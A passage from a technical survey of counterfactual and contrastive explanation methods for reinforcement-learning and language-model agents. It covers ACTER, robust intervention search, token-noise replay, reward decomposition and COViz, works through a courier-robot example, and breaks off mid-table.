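Here k is the number of changes still allowed, and k′ is the number left after action a. Apart from the minimum over P, the recursion is the one Tsirtsis and colleagues use to find the best k changes. The algorithm evaluates each action under the least favourable probabilities the bounds permit, then picks the best action. It repeats the calculation for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the value at the start reaches the target.

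Suppose the courier's target is a return of 0. If we know the transition probabilities exactly, the worst case for Slow in W is a 0.25 probability of a fall and an expected return of 1, so one change is enough. If we know only the intervals above, the worst-case expected return is −4.7. The smallest robust intervention is then to take the dry corridor, which counts as three changes and gives a return of 7 in every model. A target of 3 also requires three changes, even with known probabilities, although one change would be enough if passers-by cause the falls at low speed.

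The guarantee is cautious because the algorithm picks the worst value for each transition separately. It may therefore combine probabilities that no single causal model could produce, and propose more changes than necessary. The guarantee also covers only the average return, so individual runs can still end badly.

Lally and colleagues estimated the intervals from 100,000 simulated episodes per environment and then analysed 100 recorded episodes. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes, their policies had an average worst-case value of 34.6, which would have risen only to 34.7 with the exact transition probabilities. Policies based on the Gumbel-max model, with the same allowance for estimation error, had a worst-case value of −4.8. This suggests that the choice of causal model can matter far more than errors in the estimated probabilities, at least with this much data.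 Tsirtsis and colleagues used therapy records from 73 patients, and intervals estimated from so few would be much wider.

The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many actions had to change, especially in the less random grid world and in a task with aircraft. Some underestimation is expected, since a change that works in one model may not work in all of them. But it could mislead users, who might hear that one different action would have saved the episode when this is true only under an assumption that nobody can test.

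One of the grid-world episodes ended in a fire. With one action changed, the best policy moved the agent back towards the start at the second step. Most of the simulated alternatives then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, the policy instead altered the action that had led into the fire, and more than 60% of the alternatives reached the goal, even in an unfavourable model. The action that counts as the mistake therefore depends on whether the user wants to know how the agent could have avoided the fire or how it could have reached the goal.

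### Learning to edit a recorded episode

All of these methods need a manageable list of states. For an agent that sees images, researchers can instead train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent would observe after each action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that plausible predictions for two actions don't make a counterfactual if hidden background factors differ between them. For example, if the courier's recorded fall happened on a wet floor but the predicted video of it driving Slow shows a dry one, comparing them can't show whether driving Slow would have prevented the fall.

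Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, therefore train counterfactual world models, which receive the recorded transition as well as the alternative action. These models edit the next image that was recorded, whereas an ordinary world model generates a new one. If the researchers have a simulator, they generate pairs of outcomes with the same noise but different actions, and train the network to turn one outcome into the other. Otherwise, they train an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image. They run it backwards on the recorded image to recover the noise, then forwards from that noise with the alternative action.

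The second way was tested on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. The edited images mostly kept the recorded obstacles in place, with an average pixel error of 2.34 in the relevant area, compared with 9.57 for the ordinary world model. The game is a favourable case because the obstacles are visible and don't depend on what the player does. A puddle outside the camera's view would be much harder to preserve.

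Kim and colleagues use these models to train agents rather than explain them. To judge an action, they compare the recorded return with the returns of edited versions of the same episode, so that luck largely cancels out. In the dinosaur game, the resulting agents hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with an ordinary world model. The latter rate had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across training runs, so a few failed runs may account for much of the difference.

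For this purpose, the choice of causal model is fairly harmless. The researchers prove that exact counterfactuals from any compatible model leave the training signal correct on average, and that a poor choice only makes it noisier. Being correct on average isn't enough for an explanation, because the user wants to know about one episode. Generating the pairs with a simulator doesn't solve the problem. A programmer could write the courier's simulator with one random number for the floor or with a separate number for each speed. Both versions would produce the same probabilities, but repeating a run with the same random numbers would give a different counterfactual in each.

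### Replaying a language-model agent

The agent's own choices can be easier to reconstruct than its environment. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, drawing each one at random from a list of probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to draw them with the Gumbel-max method and reuse the same random noise after changing the prompt. For example, when A and B are the only possible tokens and the model chose A at a probability of 0.6, it will choose A again if a new prompt raises that probability to 0.7. If a system samples this way and saves its noise, the Gumbel-max model describes how the software works and doesn't have to be assumed.

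An agent's actions also have effects outside the software. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies a language model that configures a mobile-phone base station on an operator's instructions. To estimate what would have happened with different instructions, the method reuses the saved token noise and uses a simplified simulator to infer the network's noise from its recorded behaviour. In the tests, a more detailed simulator stood in for the real network, so it could be rerun with the same random seed to check the estimates. Across 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data rates was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the detailed simulator and 0.33 for a fresh run of the simplified one. Since a counterfactual may remain uncertain, the full method returns a small set of candidate reports, calibrated so that at least one is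 very likely to be close to the truth.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that reusing token noise favours the same token even when its meaning has changed. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is now to confront it. Reusing the noise makes the token "2" more likely, so the cautious agent becomes more likely to confront the lion. Pona and colleagues instead classify the recorded action by its meaning, here as cautious, and raise the probability of cautious actions in the new scene.

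In a test on short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, an older language model, an intervention changed the subject's gender. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with the abstract method and in 40% with reused token noise. This shows that the abstract method preserves the feature it was set up to preserve, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. Reusing token noise is the right choice for finding out what a particular system would have done. If the saved noise would have made the agent pick option 2, then this agent would have confronted the lion, however out of character that seems. The abstract method is better suited to asking how an agent with the same tendencies would behave in another situation.

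## Finding alternative sequences by search in a simulator

If an episode took place in a simulator, we may be able to replay it instead of inferring its noise from a causal model. We return the simulator to an earlier state, repeat the same random events and try different actions. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) use this approach in *ACTER* to find out how an agent could have avoided a failure.

They give the example of a car that hits another vehicle. We could explain the crash by showing a similar situation in which the car is in the left lane and stays safe. But if a third car was in that lane, the agent could not have moved there. A search over actions in the simulator finds only situations that the agent could have reached.

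### Replaying the steps before a failure

The user first defines a failure function F(s), which is 1 if state s counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure can be a crash or a speed that a passenger dislikes. The exact methods of Tsirtsis and colleagues compare returns, so their users would have to express the failure as a low reward.

When the agent fails in state xₙ, ACTER goes back k steps to state xₙ₋ₖ and looks for a sequence to replace the k actions that followed. Here k is the length of the window, not the number of actions that may change. A window of a few steps is enough to explain a car crash, while explaining a failed medical treatment may require a window of months or years.

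Suppose the courier's simulator saved the random number for the wet corridor, u = 0.12, when the robot drove Fast and fell. With Slow, the robot falls only if u is below 0.05, so it reaches the goal in a replay with Slow. The causal model had to infer u, so it could give only a probability, 0.25, that the robot would also have fallen with Slow. The replay gives a definite answer, but it still assumes that the same random number applies at both speeds.

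It isn't always obvious what the replay should hold fixed. Gajcin and Dusparic include the behaviour of the other cars on the road among the things held fixed. If those cars repeat their recorded movements exactly, the car behind won't brake in response when the agent slows down, and slowing down will seem more dangerous than it would have been. If the simulator repeats only its random numbers, the other cars can react.

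### What makes an alternative useful

A car that never moves can't crash, but this tells the user little about how to drive. ACTER therefore evaluates each alternative on five properties:

| Property | Formula | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 if F(x*) = 0 under the recorded random events, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Proximity | (1/k) · Σ dᵢ | low |
| Sparsity | Σ cᵢ | low |
| Stochastic certainty | probability that F(x*) = 0 under fresh random events | high |
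| Recency | 2/(k(k + 1)) · Σ i · cᵢ | low |

Here x* is the state that the alternative reaches at the end of the window. The number cᵢ is 1 if the action i steps before the failure differs from the recorded action, and 0 if it doesn't. For continuous actions, dᵢ is the size of the difference. For discrete actions, dᵢ equals cᵢ, so proximity is sparsity divided by k and measures the same thing.

These formulas follow the researchers' verbal definitions, which differ from the printed formulas in three places. The printed formula for sparsity compares each recorded action with itself, an obvious misprint that would always give zero. The formula for certainty gives the probability of avoiding failure under *all* random events, although the text and a diagram describe the share of simulated conditions in which the alternative succeeds. The paper also calls this property "stochastic uncertainty",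 though a higher value means more certainty.

The printed formula for recency lacks the factor i. Without it, changing an old action gets the same score as changing a recent one, although the measure is meant to favour recent changes. The researchers probably used the factor in their experiments. With a window of five steps, the printed formula gives 1/15, or about 0.07, for any single change, but the methods that changed only one action had average scores between 0.09 and 0.31.

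Validity depends only on the state at the end of the window, so a sequence that merely delays a crash by one step counts as a success.

### Keeping several answers

The properties can conflict. One user may want to change as little as possible, while another would change more to be safer. ACTER looks for a set of good compromises using NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm from *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002). Combining the properties into a single score would require a weight for each and would produce only one answer per search.

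Take the courier that drives Fast on ten deliveries and falls on the last, and suppose that the saved random number for the last trip is again 0.12. If we consider only the choice of speed, with a window of ten choices, we can compare several sequences:

| Deliveries driven Slow | Falls in the replay | Changes | Recency | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Last | no | 1 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
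| Last two | no | 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| First and last | no | 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| All ten | no | 10 | 1 | 0.60 |

One sequence dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. "Last two" dominates "First and last" because it has the same certainty and number of changes but a better recency score. Neither "Last" nor "All ten" dominates the other, since "Last" needs fewer changes and "All ten" is safer. The exact search by Tsirtsis and colleagues would pick "Last", but the user can see from the certainty column that this would rarely be enough on another day.

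ACTER starts with a population of sequences made by randomly altering the recorded one. In each generation, it combines parts of existing sequences and adds random changes to produce as many new sequences as there are old ones. It pools the old and new sequences so that good ones aren't lost, then sorts the pool into fronts. The first front contains every sequence that no other sequence dominates. ACTER sets these aside and forms the next front in the same way from the remaining sequences, repeating this until it has sorted the whole pool.

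The algorithm fills the next generation with whole fronts, starting with the best, until one no longer fits. From that front, it takes the sequences that are least like the others. To find them, it sorts the front by each objective, measures the gap between each sequence's two neighbours, and adds up the gaps across all objectives. Sequences with the highest or lowest value on any objective always rank first. This preserves variety without a setting for how different the answers should be.

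ACTER treats validity as a constraint and the other four properties as objectives, although one of the paper's formulas lists all five as objectives. Without the constraint, the answers would always include the recorded failure itself, because that sequence has no changes and so no other sequence could dominate it.

### Crashes and dying plants

Gajcin and Dusparic trained an agent to drive on a simulated highway and ran it for 1,000 episodes, of which 247 ended in a crash. At each step, the agent could move one lane left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. ACTER searched for alternatives to the last five actions.

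The five comparison methods each used a rule to pick an important action, then tried random replacements for it. One used the HIGHLIGHTS score, and the others used interestingness measures, such as how uncertain the agent was. ACTER found a way to avoid the crash in 89% of cases, compared with 53% for the best of the other methods, which replaced actions the agent was uncertain about. ACTER's answers also had the highest average certainty, 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the next best method. These averages are not strictly comparable, because each covers only the crashes that the method found a way to avoid.

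ACTER changed 1.5 of the five actions on average, while the other methods could change only one, so its advantage may come largely from being allowed more changes. Exhaustive search would have been a fairer comparison. There are only 180 sequences with one or two changes, fewer than the roughly 300 that ACTER generated for each crash. Checking all 3,125 possible sequences would also have shown whether the agent could have avoided the remaining 11% of crashes within five steps.

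In the second task, the agent grew a tomato plant. At each step it could give the plant between one and ten litres of water or harvest it. The plant died in 62 of 2,000 episodes, and ACTER found an alternative for all 62 by searching the last ten actions. The HIGHLIGHTS rule found one for 92% of them by changing a single action, whereas ACTER changed about four.

The average certainty in this task was 0.0 for every method that found any alternatives, so none of the alternatives still worked when the weather changed. Gajcin and Dusparic still describe ACTER as the best on certainty in both tasks. The zeros are also hard to reconcile with their remark that plants often died because the agent harvested too late, since harvesting earlier should help in many kinds of weather.

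ACTER offered an average of 2.36 alternatives per crash, compared with at most 1.72 for the other methods. In the farm task it offered an average of 2.04, and no other method offered more than one. ACTER also scored highest for how much the alternatives for one failure differed, both in their actions and in their properties. Its action diversity on the highway was 0.37, compared with 0.15 for the next best method. However, the printed formulas add up the differences between all pairs instead of averaging them, so a method that produces more alternatives tends to score higher even if they are no more varied.

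The researchers did not compare ACTER with the methods of Tsirtsis and colleagues, which would have been the most obvious comparison. They discuss those methods in their review of earlier research, but present ACTER as the first method that can offer an action sequence to prevent an unwanted outcome.

### Whether the sequences help people correct failures

To test the explanations, Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 online participants ten examples of highway crashes. One group saw which past action to change and what the car could have done instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then looked at nine new crashes without explanations, said which action was responsible and suggested a replacement.

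| | Full sequence | Responsible action only |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The alternatives made no significant difference to either result, but participants who had seen them rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the agent. The researchers find this false confidence worrying. The evidence for it is weak, though, because they ran eight one-sided tests on the ratings, and none of the differences would be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. People could also be expected to find an explanation more detailed and actionable when it contained an additional action.

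The study was a demanding test of the explanations, because participants had to learn from ten crashes how to prevent different ones. A developer might only want to know what went wrong in a particular crash. Every test crash had exactly one solution, so the study could not test whether having several alternatives to choose from helps. Since everyone saw some kind of explanation, we don't know whether either kind was better than none. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the sequences were too complex for people without experience of reinforcement learning, and plan to test experts.

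### "Even if" explanations and the cost of replaying

Sometimes a replay shows that a different action would not have helped. If the courier's saved random number had been 0.03, the robot would have fallen even if it had driven Slow. Psychologists call such statements semifactuals. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) adapts the search to find them, but uses them to explain the agent's choices instead of its failures. Its two algorithms look for different situations in which the agent would still choose the same action. One changes the agent's recent actions and the other tries out future ones.

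They tested the explanations on 90 people, using a small grid game in which the agent has to shoot a dragon. After seeing nine examples, participants predicted the agent's next action in new situations. They were right 75.00% of the time with explanations based on past actions, 77.58% with explanations based on future actions, and 68.62% with a method adapted from supervised learning. The differences were not significant.

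Replaying can also be slow. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applied a related search to an agent that moves bicycles between five simulated hire stations, looking for earlier actions that would have led the agent to a different decision now. The search succeeded for 99 of 100 situations but took about 71 seconds each time. It also returned only one answer per situation, although NSGA-II can keep many. The researchers first had to modify the simulator so that it could restart from any intermediate state.

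Every situation the search found was possible. After many hours of training, a neural network generated alternative situations directly in less than a millisecond each, but 18% of them broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold.

### Small changes to continuous actions

ACTER can handle continuous actions, such as an insulin dose or an engine's thrust, by averaging the differences. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* measures each difference relative to the recorded action:

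D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ),

where aₜ is the recorded action, a′ₜ is the alternative and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose δ is 0.001. Reducing an insulin dose from 0.50 to 0.48 units adds 0.04 to the distance, and reducing it from 0.05 to 0.03 adds 0.39. Raising a dose from 0 to 0.02 adds 20. The measure therefore strongly discourages acting where the record shows no action, which may be exactly where the mistake was.

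The goal is to find the trajectory closest to the recorded one, as measured by the distance D, that starts in the same state and has a higher return G. In a variant, the user can also fix a rule for certain states. A doctor might require a dose of 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. In the paper's example, the recorded treatment has a return of 12.8 over an hour. An alternative that follows this rule has a return of 13.7 and a distance of 1.13.

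The method doesn't search for a new sequence each time. It trains a second policy to produce alternatives for a whole set of recordings, by maximising the average of

G − λ · D,

where λ sets the price of moving away from the record. This replaces the strict requirement of a higher return, so the trained policy may also produce worse trajectories. The training uses TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. One neural network chooses the actions and two others estimate their Q-values, and the algorithm relies on the lower of the two estimates to avoid excessive optimism. The new policy starts from the first state of a recording, acts until the end and only then receives the penalty for distance. For the variant with a fixed rule, the rule takes over whenever the policy enters one of the restricted states, and the policy resumes control once it has left them.

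*Exploring counterfactuals in continuous action reinforcement learning* (2025) acknowledges that a single penalty at the end may give too little guidance in long tasks. Another difficulty is that the new policy sees only the current state, not the recording its actions will be compared with. If two recordings pass through the same state with different doses, the policy can't stay close to both.

The researchers tested the method on a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes and on a continuous version of LunarLander. They cut recordings into stretches of 20 steps and counted a success if at least one of ten generated trajectories had a higher return than the recorded stretch. For comparison, they reran the policy that had produced the recordings. The table shows the average success rates over seven training runs.

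| Method | Diabetes, one patient | Diabetes, several patients | Lander, one gravity | Lander, several gravities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, no fixed rule | 53% | 44% | 81% | 82% |
| Original policy in restricted states | 47% | 40% | 65% | 54% |
| Fixed action in restricted states | 53% | 48% | 31% | 42% |
| Rerun of the original policy | 44% | 39% | 61% | 50% |

The improvement for diabetes is small. Each test set contained 18 stretches, so the difference between 53% and 44% is less than two stretches. The lander results are more convincing, although there were only 12 stretches. The fixed action did badly there, presumably because it switched the engines off whenever the spacecraft was hardly moving sideways, when it often needs them to slow its descent.

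To check whether the increase in return was worth the larger change in actions, the researchers counted an alternative as advantageous if its gain in return, relative to that of the rerun, exceeded its relative distance. Without a fixed rule, the alternative was advantageous in 67% of the usable cases for one diabetes patient and 86% for several. For the lander, the figures were 38% with one gravity setting and 94% with several. The researchers attribute the higher percentages with several patients or gravity settings to more varied training. They did not test whether the alternatives help patients or doctors understand a treatment.

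### Fixed or fresh randomness

The new policy in the continuous method acts under fresh random events, so a higher return may be due to luck. Suppose the courier could choose any speed, and it fell while driving at a certain speed, for a return of −12. If it tries again at almost the same speed, it will probably reach the goal, for a return of about 8. This trajectory has a higher return and is almost identical to the record, so it is a nearly perfect answer by the paper's definition, but it doesn't explain the fall. Training on the average return reduces this problem, but the tests reintroduce it by counting the best of ten attempts.

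ACTER uses the recorded events to check what would have happened, and new ones to check whether the same advice would work again. This is an advantage over the continuous method and the exact search, but it requires much more control over the simulator.

| | Exact search by Tsirtsis and colleagues | ACTER | Continuous-action method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Transition probabilities and a causal model | A simulator that can repeat past random events | A simulator that can start from recorded states |
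| Random events | Inferred from the record | Recorded for validity, fresh for certainty | Fresh |
| Aim | Highest average return with at most k changes | No failure, with few and recent changes | Higher return with small changes |
| Answer | One policy for the episode | Several action sequences | One policy for many recordings |
| Guarantee | Optimal on average under the model | None | None |

Without a replayable simulator, a learned model may be able to infer the random events. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tests this with tasks such as steering an underwater robot in an unknown current. After observing the result of one action, a planner had to reach a goal that a different action would have reached under the same disturbance. With two further attempts, the planner succeeded in 51–97% of cases, depending on the task, when its model used the observed result, compared with 9–24% when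 its model ignored it. The benefit depends on whether the disturbance also affects the alternative action.

*WhatIf* (2026) describes a method for robots that handle objects. The method infers the physical conditions of a failed attempt and searches for the action that would have worked best in them. If no action would have improved on the recorded one, it treats the failure as unavoidable. When the robot tries again, the method keeps the lasting conditions, such as an object's weight, but draws new values for passing disturbances. For the courier, it would keep the puddle but not the passer-by. A simulator that controls all its randomness with a single seed can't make this distinction, so its programmer would have to record lasting conditions and passing disturbances separately.

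## Answering the question "why this and not that?"

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected, and rarely want a list of all its causes. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on everyday explanation, calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil, terms taken from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In one example, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That explanation answers someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat is a reason to do either.

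The same goes for the courier robot. "It has a delivery to make" explains why it leaves the junction S, but not why it takes Long, since Short also leads to the goal. A useful answer gives a difference between the two courses, such as the wet floor. Lipton argues that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than requests for a complete explanation, and that they make sense only if the fact and the foil share much of their history.

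In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) separates questions about two real events from questions that compare a real event with a hypothetical alternative, or foil. If someone asks why the courier drove Slow in the wet corridor but Fast in a damp one, both events happened and the records show how the situations differed. If someone asks why it took Long rather than Short, the foil never happened. To answer this second kind of question, a system has to work out which foil the user means, turn it into an action, a sequence or a policy, simulate both courses, choose the differences worth reporting and present them. The simulation can use fresh randomness instead of reusing the noise from a past run, because the question is about a choice the agent made before the outcome was known.

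"Why not the short way?" is already ambiguous, because it doesn't specify a speed. If the simulated robot takes Short and then follows its own policy, it drives Slow in the wet corridor, W, with an expected return of 5 and a 5% risk of falling. If the user meant driving fast, the expected return is 4 and the risk is 20%. Long has an expected return of 7, so it is the better choice in both cases, but for different reasons.

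### Working out what the user expected

Users often leave the foil unsaid. When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said it was because that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) opens with this example and tests how listeners infer the foil.

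The researchers divided 200 people into four groups and gave each group the same 15 short scenarios. The first group read a question, such as why Sally opened a window, and picked which of three alternatives, or foils, the questioner had in mind. The second group said what could happen next, before learning what the person in the scenario did. The third group knew what the person did and chose the alternative closest to it. The fourth group also knew, and said what could have happened instead. The fourth group's answers predicted the first group's choices best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the third group and 0.58 for the second. Knowing what someone did seems to change which alternatives come to mind.

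Four language models did the same task. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two small models matched in 6 and 5, and guessing would match in 5. The questioners were fictional, so the study shows how much listeners agree with one another, but not whether they identify what a real questioner meant.

A system can also avoid guessing by letting the user name the alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) covers agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and plans. One such agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A complete explanation contains six factors, including the absence of a colleague whose office has a coffee machine. If the user asks why the agent took its own card rather than someone else's, only two factors remain, namely that its own card was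 available and that it prefers to use that one.

When the user names no foil, Winikoff's method considers every action that could have replaced the chosen one and keeps each factor that is relevant to at least one of them. The answer covers the foil the user had in mind if that foil is valid, but the user has to find the relevant part of a longer answer. The method also assumes that people ask about the first action that surprised them, so it doesn't explain earlier steps. Someone who asks why the courier drove Slow in W would not learn why it was in W.

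*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses the absence of the action as the foil. Its agent draws up schedules for nurses and incurs penalties for breaking rules. To explain why a nurse has a certain shift, the program computes what would have happened without that assignment and reports any undesirable result, such as an understaffed ward. This kind of foil is clear at the courier's junction, where "not Long" can only mean Short. If there were five corridors, the program would have to choose the replacement, which might not be the one the user had in mind.

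### Turning the question into a policy

The method of van der Waa and colleagues starts from a foil that the user states and carries out all the remaining steps. First, it translates the agent's states into concepts that people use. In their grid world, a state contains the agent's coordinates and what is on the neighbouring squares. A set of classifiers turns this into statements such as "next to a trap". Another function predicts the outcomes of an action, such as ending up in the forest, and marks each as good or bad. Developers choose these concepts in advance, so an explanation can't mention anything they left out.

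The method then builds a policy for the foil. It adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions that the user asked about:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_user(s, a).

The bonus should be just large enough for the user's action to beat the agent's own choice. It shrinks with the distance d from the state in which the user asked the question, by a factor of

w = exp(−(d/σ)²),

so the simulated agent gradually returns to its normal behaviour. A larger σ makes it follow the user's plan for longer.

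Suppose the user asks why the courier doesn't take Short and then drive Fast. At S, the bonus is the gap between the two Q-values plus 10%, or 2.2. This raises Short from 5 to 7.2, so the simulated robot takes the short way. In W, Slow is worth 6 and Fast 5, so the full bonus for Fast would be 1.1. Because W is one step away from S, this bonus is multiplied by a factor that depends on σ. With σ = 1, the factor is 0.37 and the bonus is 0.40, which raises Fast only to 5.40, so the robot drives Slow. With σ = 4, the factor is 0.94 and the bonus is 1.03, which raises Fast to 6.03, so the robot drives Fast. The user's question is the same in both cases, but the foil the system simulates depends on σ, a technical setting.

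These figures follow the researchers' description of what the bonus should achieve. Their printed formula uses the difference in immediate rewards, with the user's action first. Since Long and Short both carry a penalty of 1, the formula would give Short no bonus, and the simulated robot would still take Long.

Van der Waa and colleagues consider it an advantage that the simulated agent may depart from the user's plan. They argue that if it always obeyed, the simulation wouldn't show how the agent itself would behave. This is a good reason if the user wants to know what the agent would do after a different start, but a poor one if the user has a complete plan in mind and wants to know what is wrong with it.

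The method then simulates both policies for a set number of steps and lists the concepts and outcomes along each path. It explains the agent's behaviour by reporting what appears on the agent's path but not on the foil's. A longer version also reports what appears only on the foil's path. Templates turn the lists into sentences about the situations the agent will come across and the expected good and bad outcomes.

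Two of these choices work badly for the courier. The method can take the most probable transition at every step to get a single path. A robot that takes Short and drives Fast reaches the goal on that path, because it falls only one time in five. The researchers mention that one could instead track all the possible states, but their templates have no place for probabilities. Comparing lists also removes whatever the two courses share. If someone asks why the robot drives Slow rather than Fast in W, the comparison would leave out the fall because it is possible at both speeds, even though the risk is four times as high at Fast.

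Their survey measured 82 people's preferences using example explanations that the researchers wrote in advance. Some of these contrasted the agent's choice with the second-best action or policy. Participants did not ask questions of their own, so the survey did not test how well the method builds foils.

### Which rewards make the difference

Q-values tell the user which action is better, but not in what respect. Reward decomposition splits the reward into meaningful components and learns a separate Q-value for each. The agent acts on their sum:

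Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The courier's reward has three components:

| Course | Driving | Goal | Fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | −3 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Short, then Slow | −4 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Short, then Fast | −2 | 8 | −2 | 4 |

The table shows why the continuation matters. If the robot would drive Slow, half of Long's advantage of 2 comes from the driving cost, which is higher on the short way. If it would drive Fast, the short way has the lower driving cost, and the risk of falling is the only reason to avoid it. A user who meant "Short, then Fast" but received the figures for "Short, then Slow" would wrongly conclude that their plan has a higher driving cost than Long.

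The components add up to the correct total only if they are all calculated for the same continuation. If each were calculated for the actions that maximise it, the driving component would be based on Fast, at −2, and the other two on Slow, at 9.5 and −0.5. The total for Short would then be 7, the same as for Long, although no way of driving through W achieves that total.

Septon, Huber and colleagues tested reward decomposition together with summaries in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents with different priorities, such as a highway driver that received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for using the right-hand lane. Participants judged which of two reward components an agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them. Some saw clips, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random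 from the agent's runs. Others saw still images of the same moments, with bars showing the component Q-values.

The analysis covered 127 people for the highway and 159 for Pac-Man. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both tasks, however the researchers chose the moments (p < 0.02 for the highway and p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars was no better overall than showing the bars for random moments. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For the driver that favoured speed, people were right 55% of the time with the combination and 44% with bars for random moments, but the confidence intervals overlap.

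The task gave the bars a large advantage, because participants could almost read the answer off them. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. The Pac-Man version also showed bars only for the action the agent chose, so it explained what the agent expected to gain without contrasting this with a foil.

Reward decomposition normally changes how the agent learns. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train additional models next to it, which they call influence predictors. Each one learns from a single source of reward c, and ignores whether that reward is positive or negative:

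U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ · max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from that source and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. States close to a danger therefore get a high value from the predictor for that danger.

When a user proposes another action, the system forces the agent to take it and then lets the agent continue on its own. Users can also specify a longer sequence of actions. The system compares the average influence of each reward source along the two paths and describes the differences in words. In one example, a robot goes down around a wall although the way up looks shorter, and the explanation is that the upper route passes close to some stairs.

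For the courier, without discounting, the influence of falls in W is 0.20 × 10 = 2. It is also 2 at S, because the robot could get from there to W, and 0 in the dry corridor. The average is (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 along the long way and (2 + 2)/2 = 2 along the short way. The explanation would correctly point to the danger of falling. But it would be the same for a robot that drives Slow, because the formula takes the highest value in each state, and in W that is the value for Fast. The user would learn that falls matter on the short way, but not how much of that risk the robot would take.

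In a study with 81 people, an agent had to reach a green square by going up or down past coloured shapes, some dangerous. Participants predicted its direction in three episodes and saw the correct answer after each. The researchers rigged the first episode so that every prediction was wrong, and counted only the other two. With the influence explanations, 86% of people got both right, compared with 67% of those who saw the average Q-values of the two routes, 63% of those who saw a heat map of the agent's values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between 86% and 55% was statistically significant.

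Unlike the Q-values and heat maps, the influence explanations named the dangerous shape, which was exactly what participants needed to know for the next episode. The result is therefore good evidence for naming the cause in words, but weaker evidence for the method of finding it. Each decision also had only one alternative direction, so the system could not pick the wrong foil.

The predictors are separate models, so they may not match the agent. Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how often the action with the highest positive minus negative influence was the one the agent chose. It was 72% of the time, and 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. In the survival game Crafter, they used 15 predictors, and the combined values differed from the agent's own by about 3% over nine test runs. But the explanations refer to the individual predictors' values, which can be wrong even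 when the combined value is close to the agent's.

### Showing both courses side by side

A system can also show both courses of action and let the user find the differences, instead of describing them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents a method called COViz that does this. In each state the agent visits, COViz forces it to take its second-best action once, then lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps (seven in the study). The video shows the real agent and marks where it would have been with a red rectangle.

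COViz can use any state the agent visited, or pick the most important ones for a summary. It measures a state's importance by how much the agent's valuations of the final states of the two courses differ, as DISAGREEMENTS does when it compares two agents. This measure suits a highway without an end. In a task with a goal, the difference is zero whenever both courses reach the goal within the clip, even if the agent collects far less reward on one of them.

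In this version, the foil is the agent's second-best action rather than one the user chooses. Amitai and colleagues assume that this is the most relevant alternative, though they note that users could select another. But the agent's Q-values determine which action is second-best, and the user may have expected something quite different. At S, the courier's second-best action is Short, after which its own policy drives Slow, so COViz would never show Short followed by Fast there. In 19 runs out of 20, the video would show the robot reaching the goal by the short way in two moves instead of three. A viewer who didn't see the costs might well conclude that the robot had made a mistake.

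Reward decomposition supplies that missing information, and the researchers tested the two together. Their three highway drivers had different priorities, and participants again judged which of two reward components mattered more to each driver. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, each of 49 people saw all three types of explanation for individual decisions.

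| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
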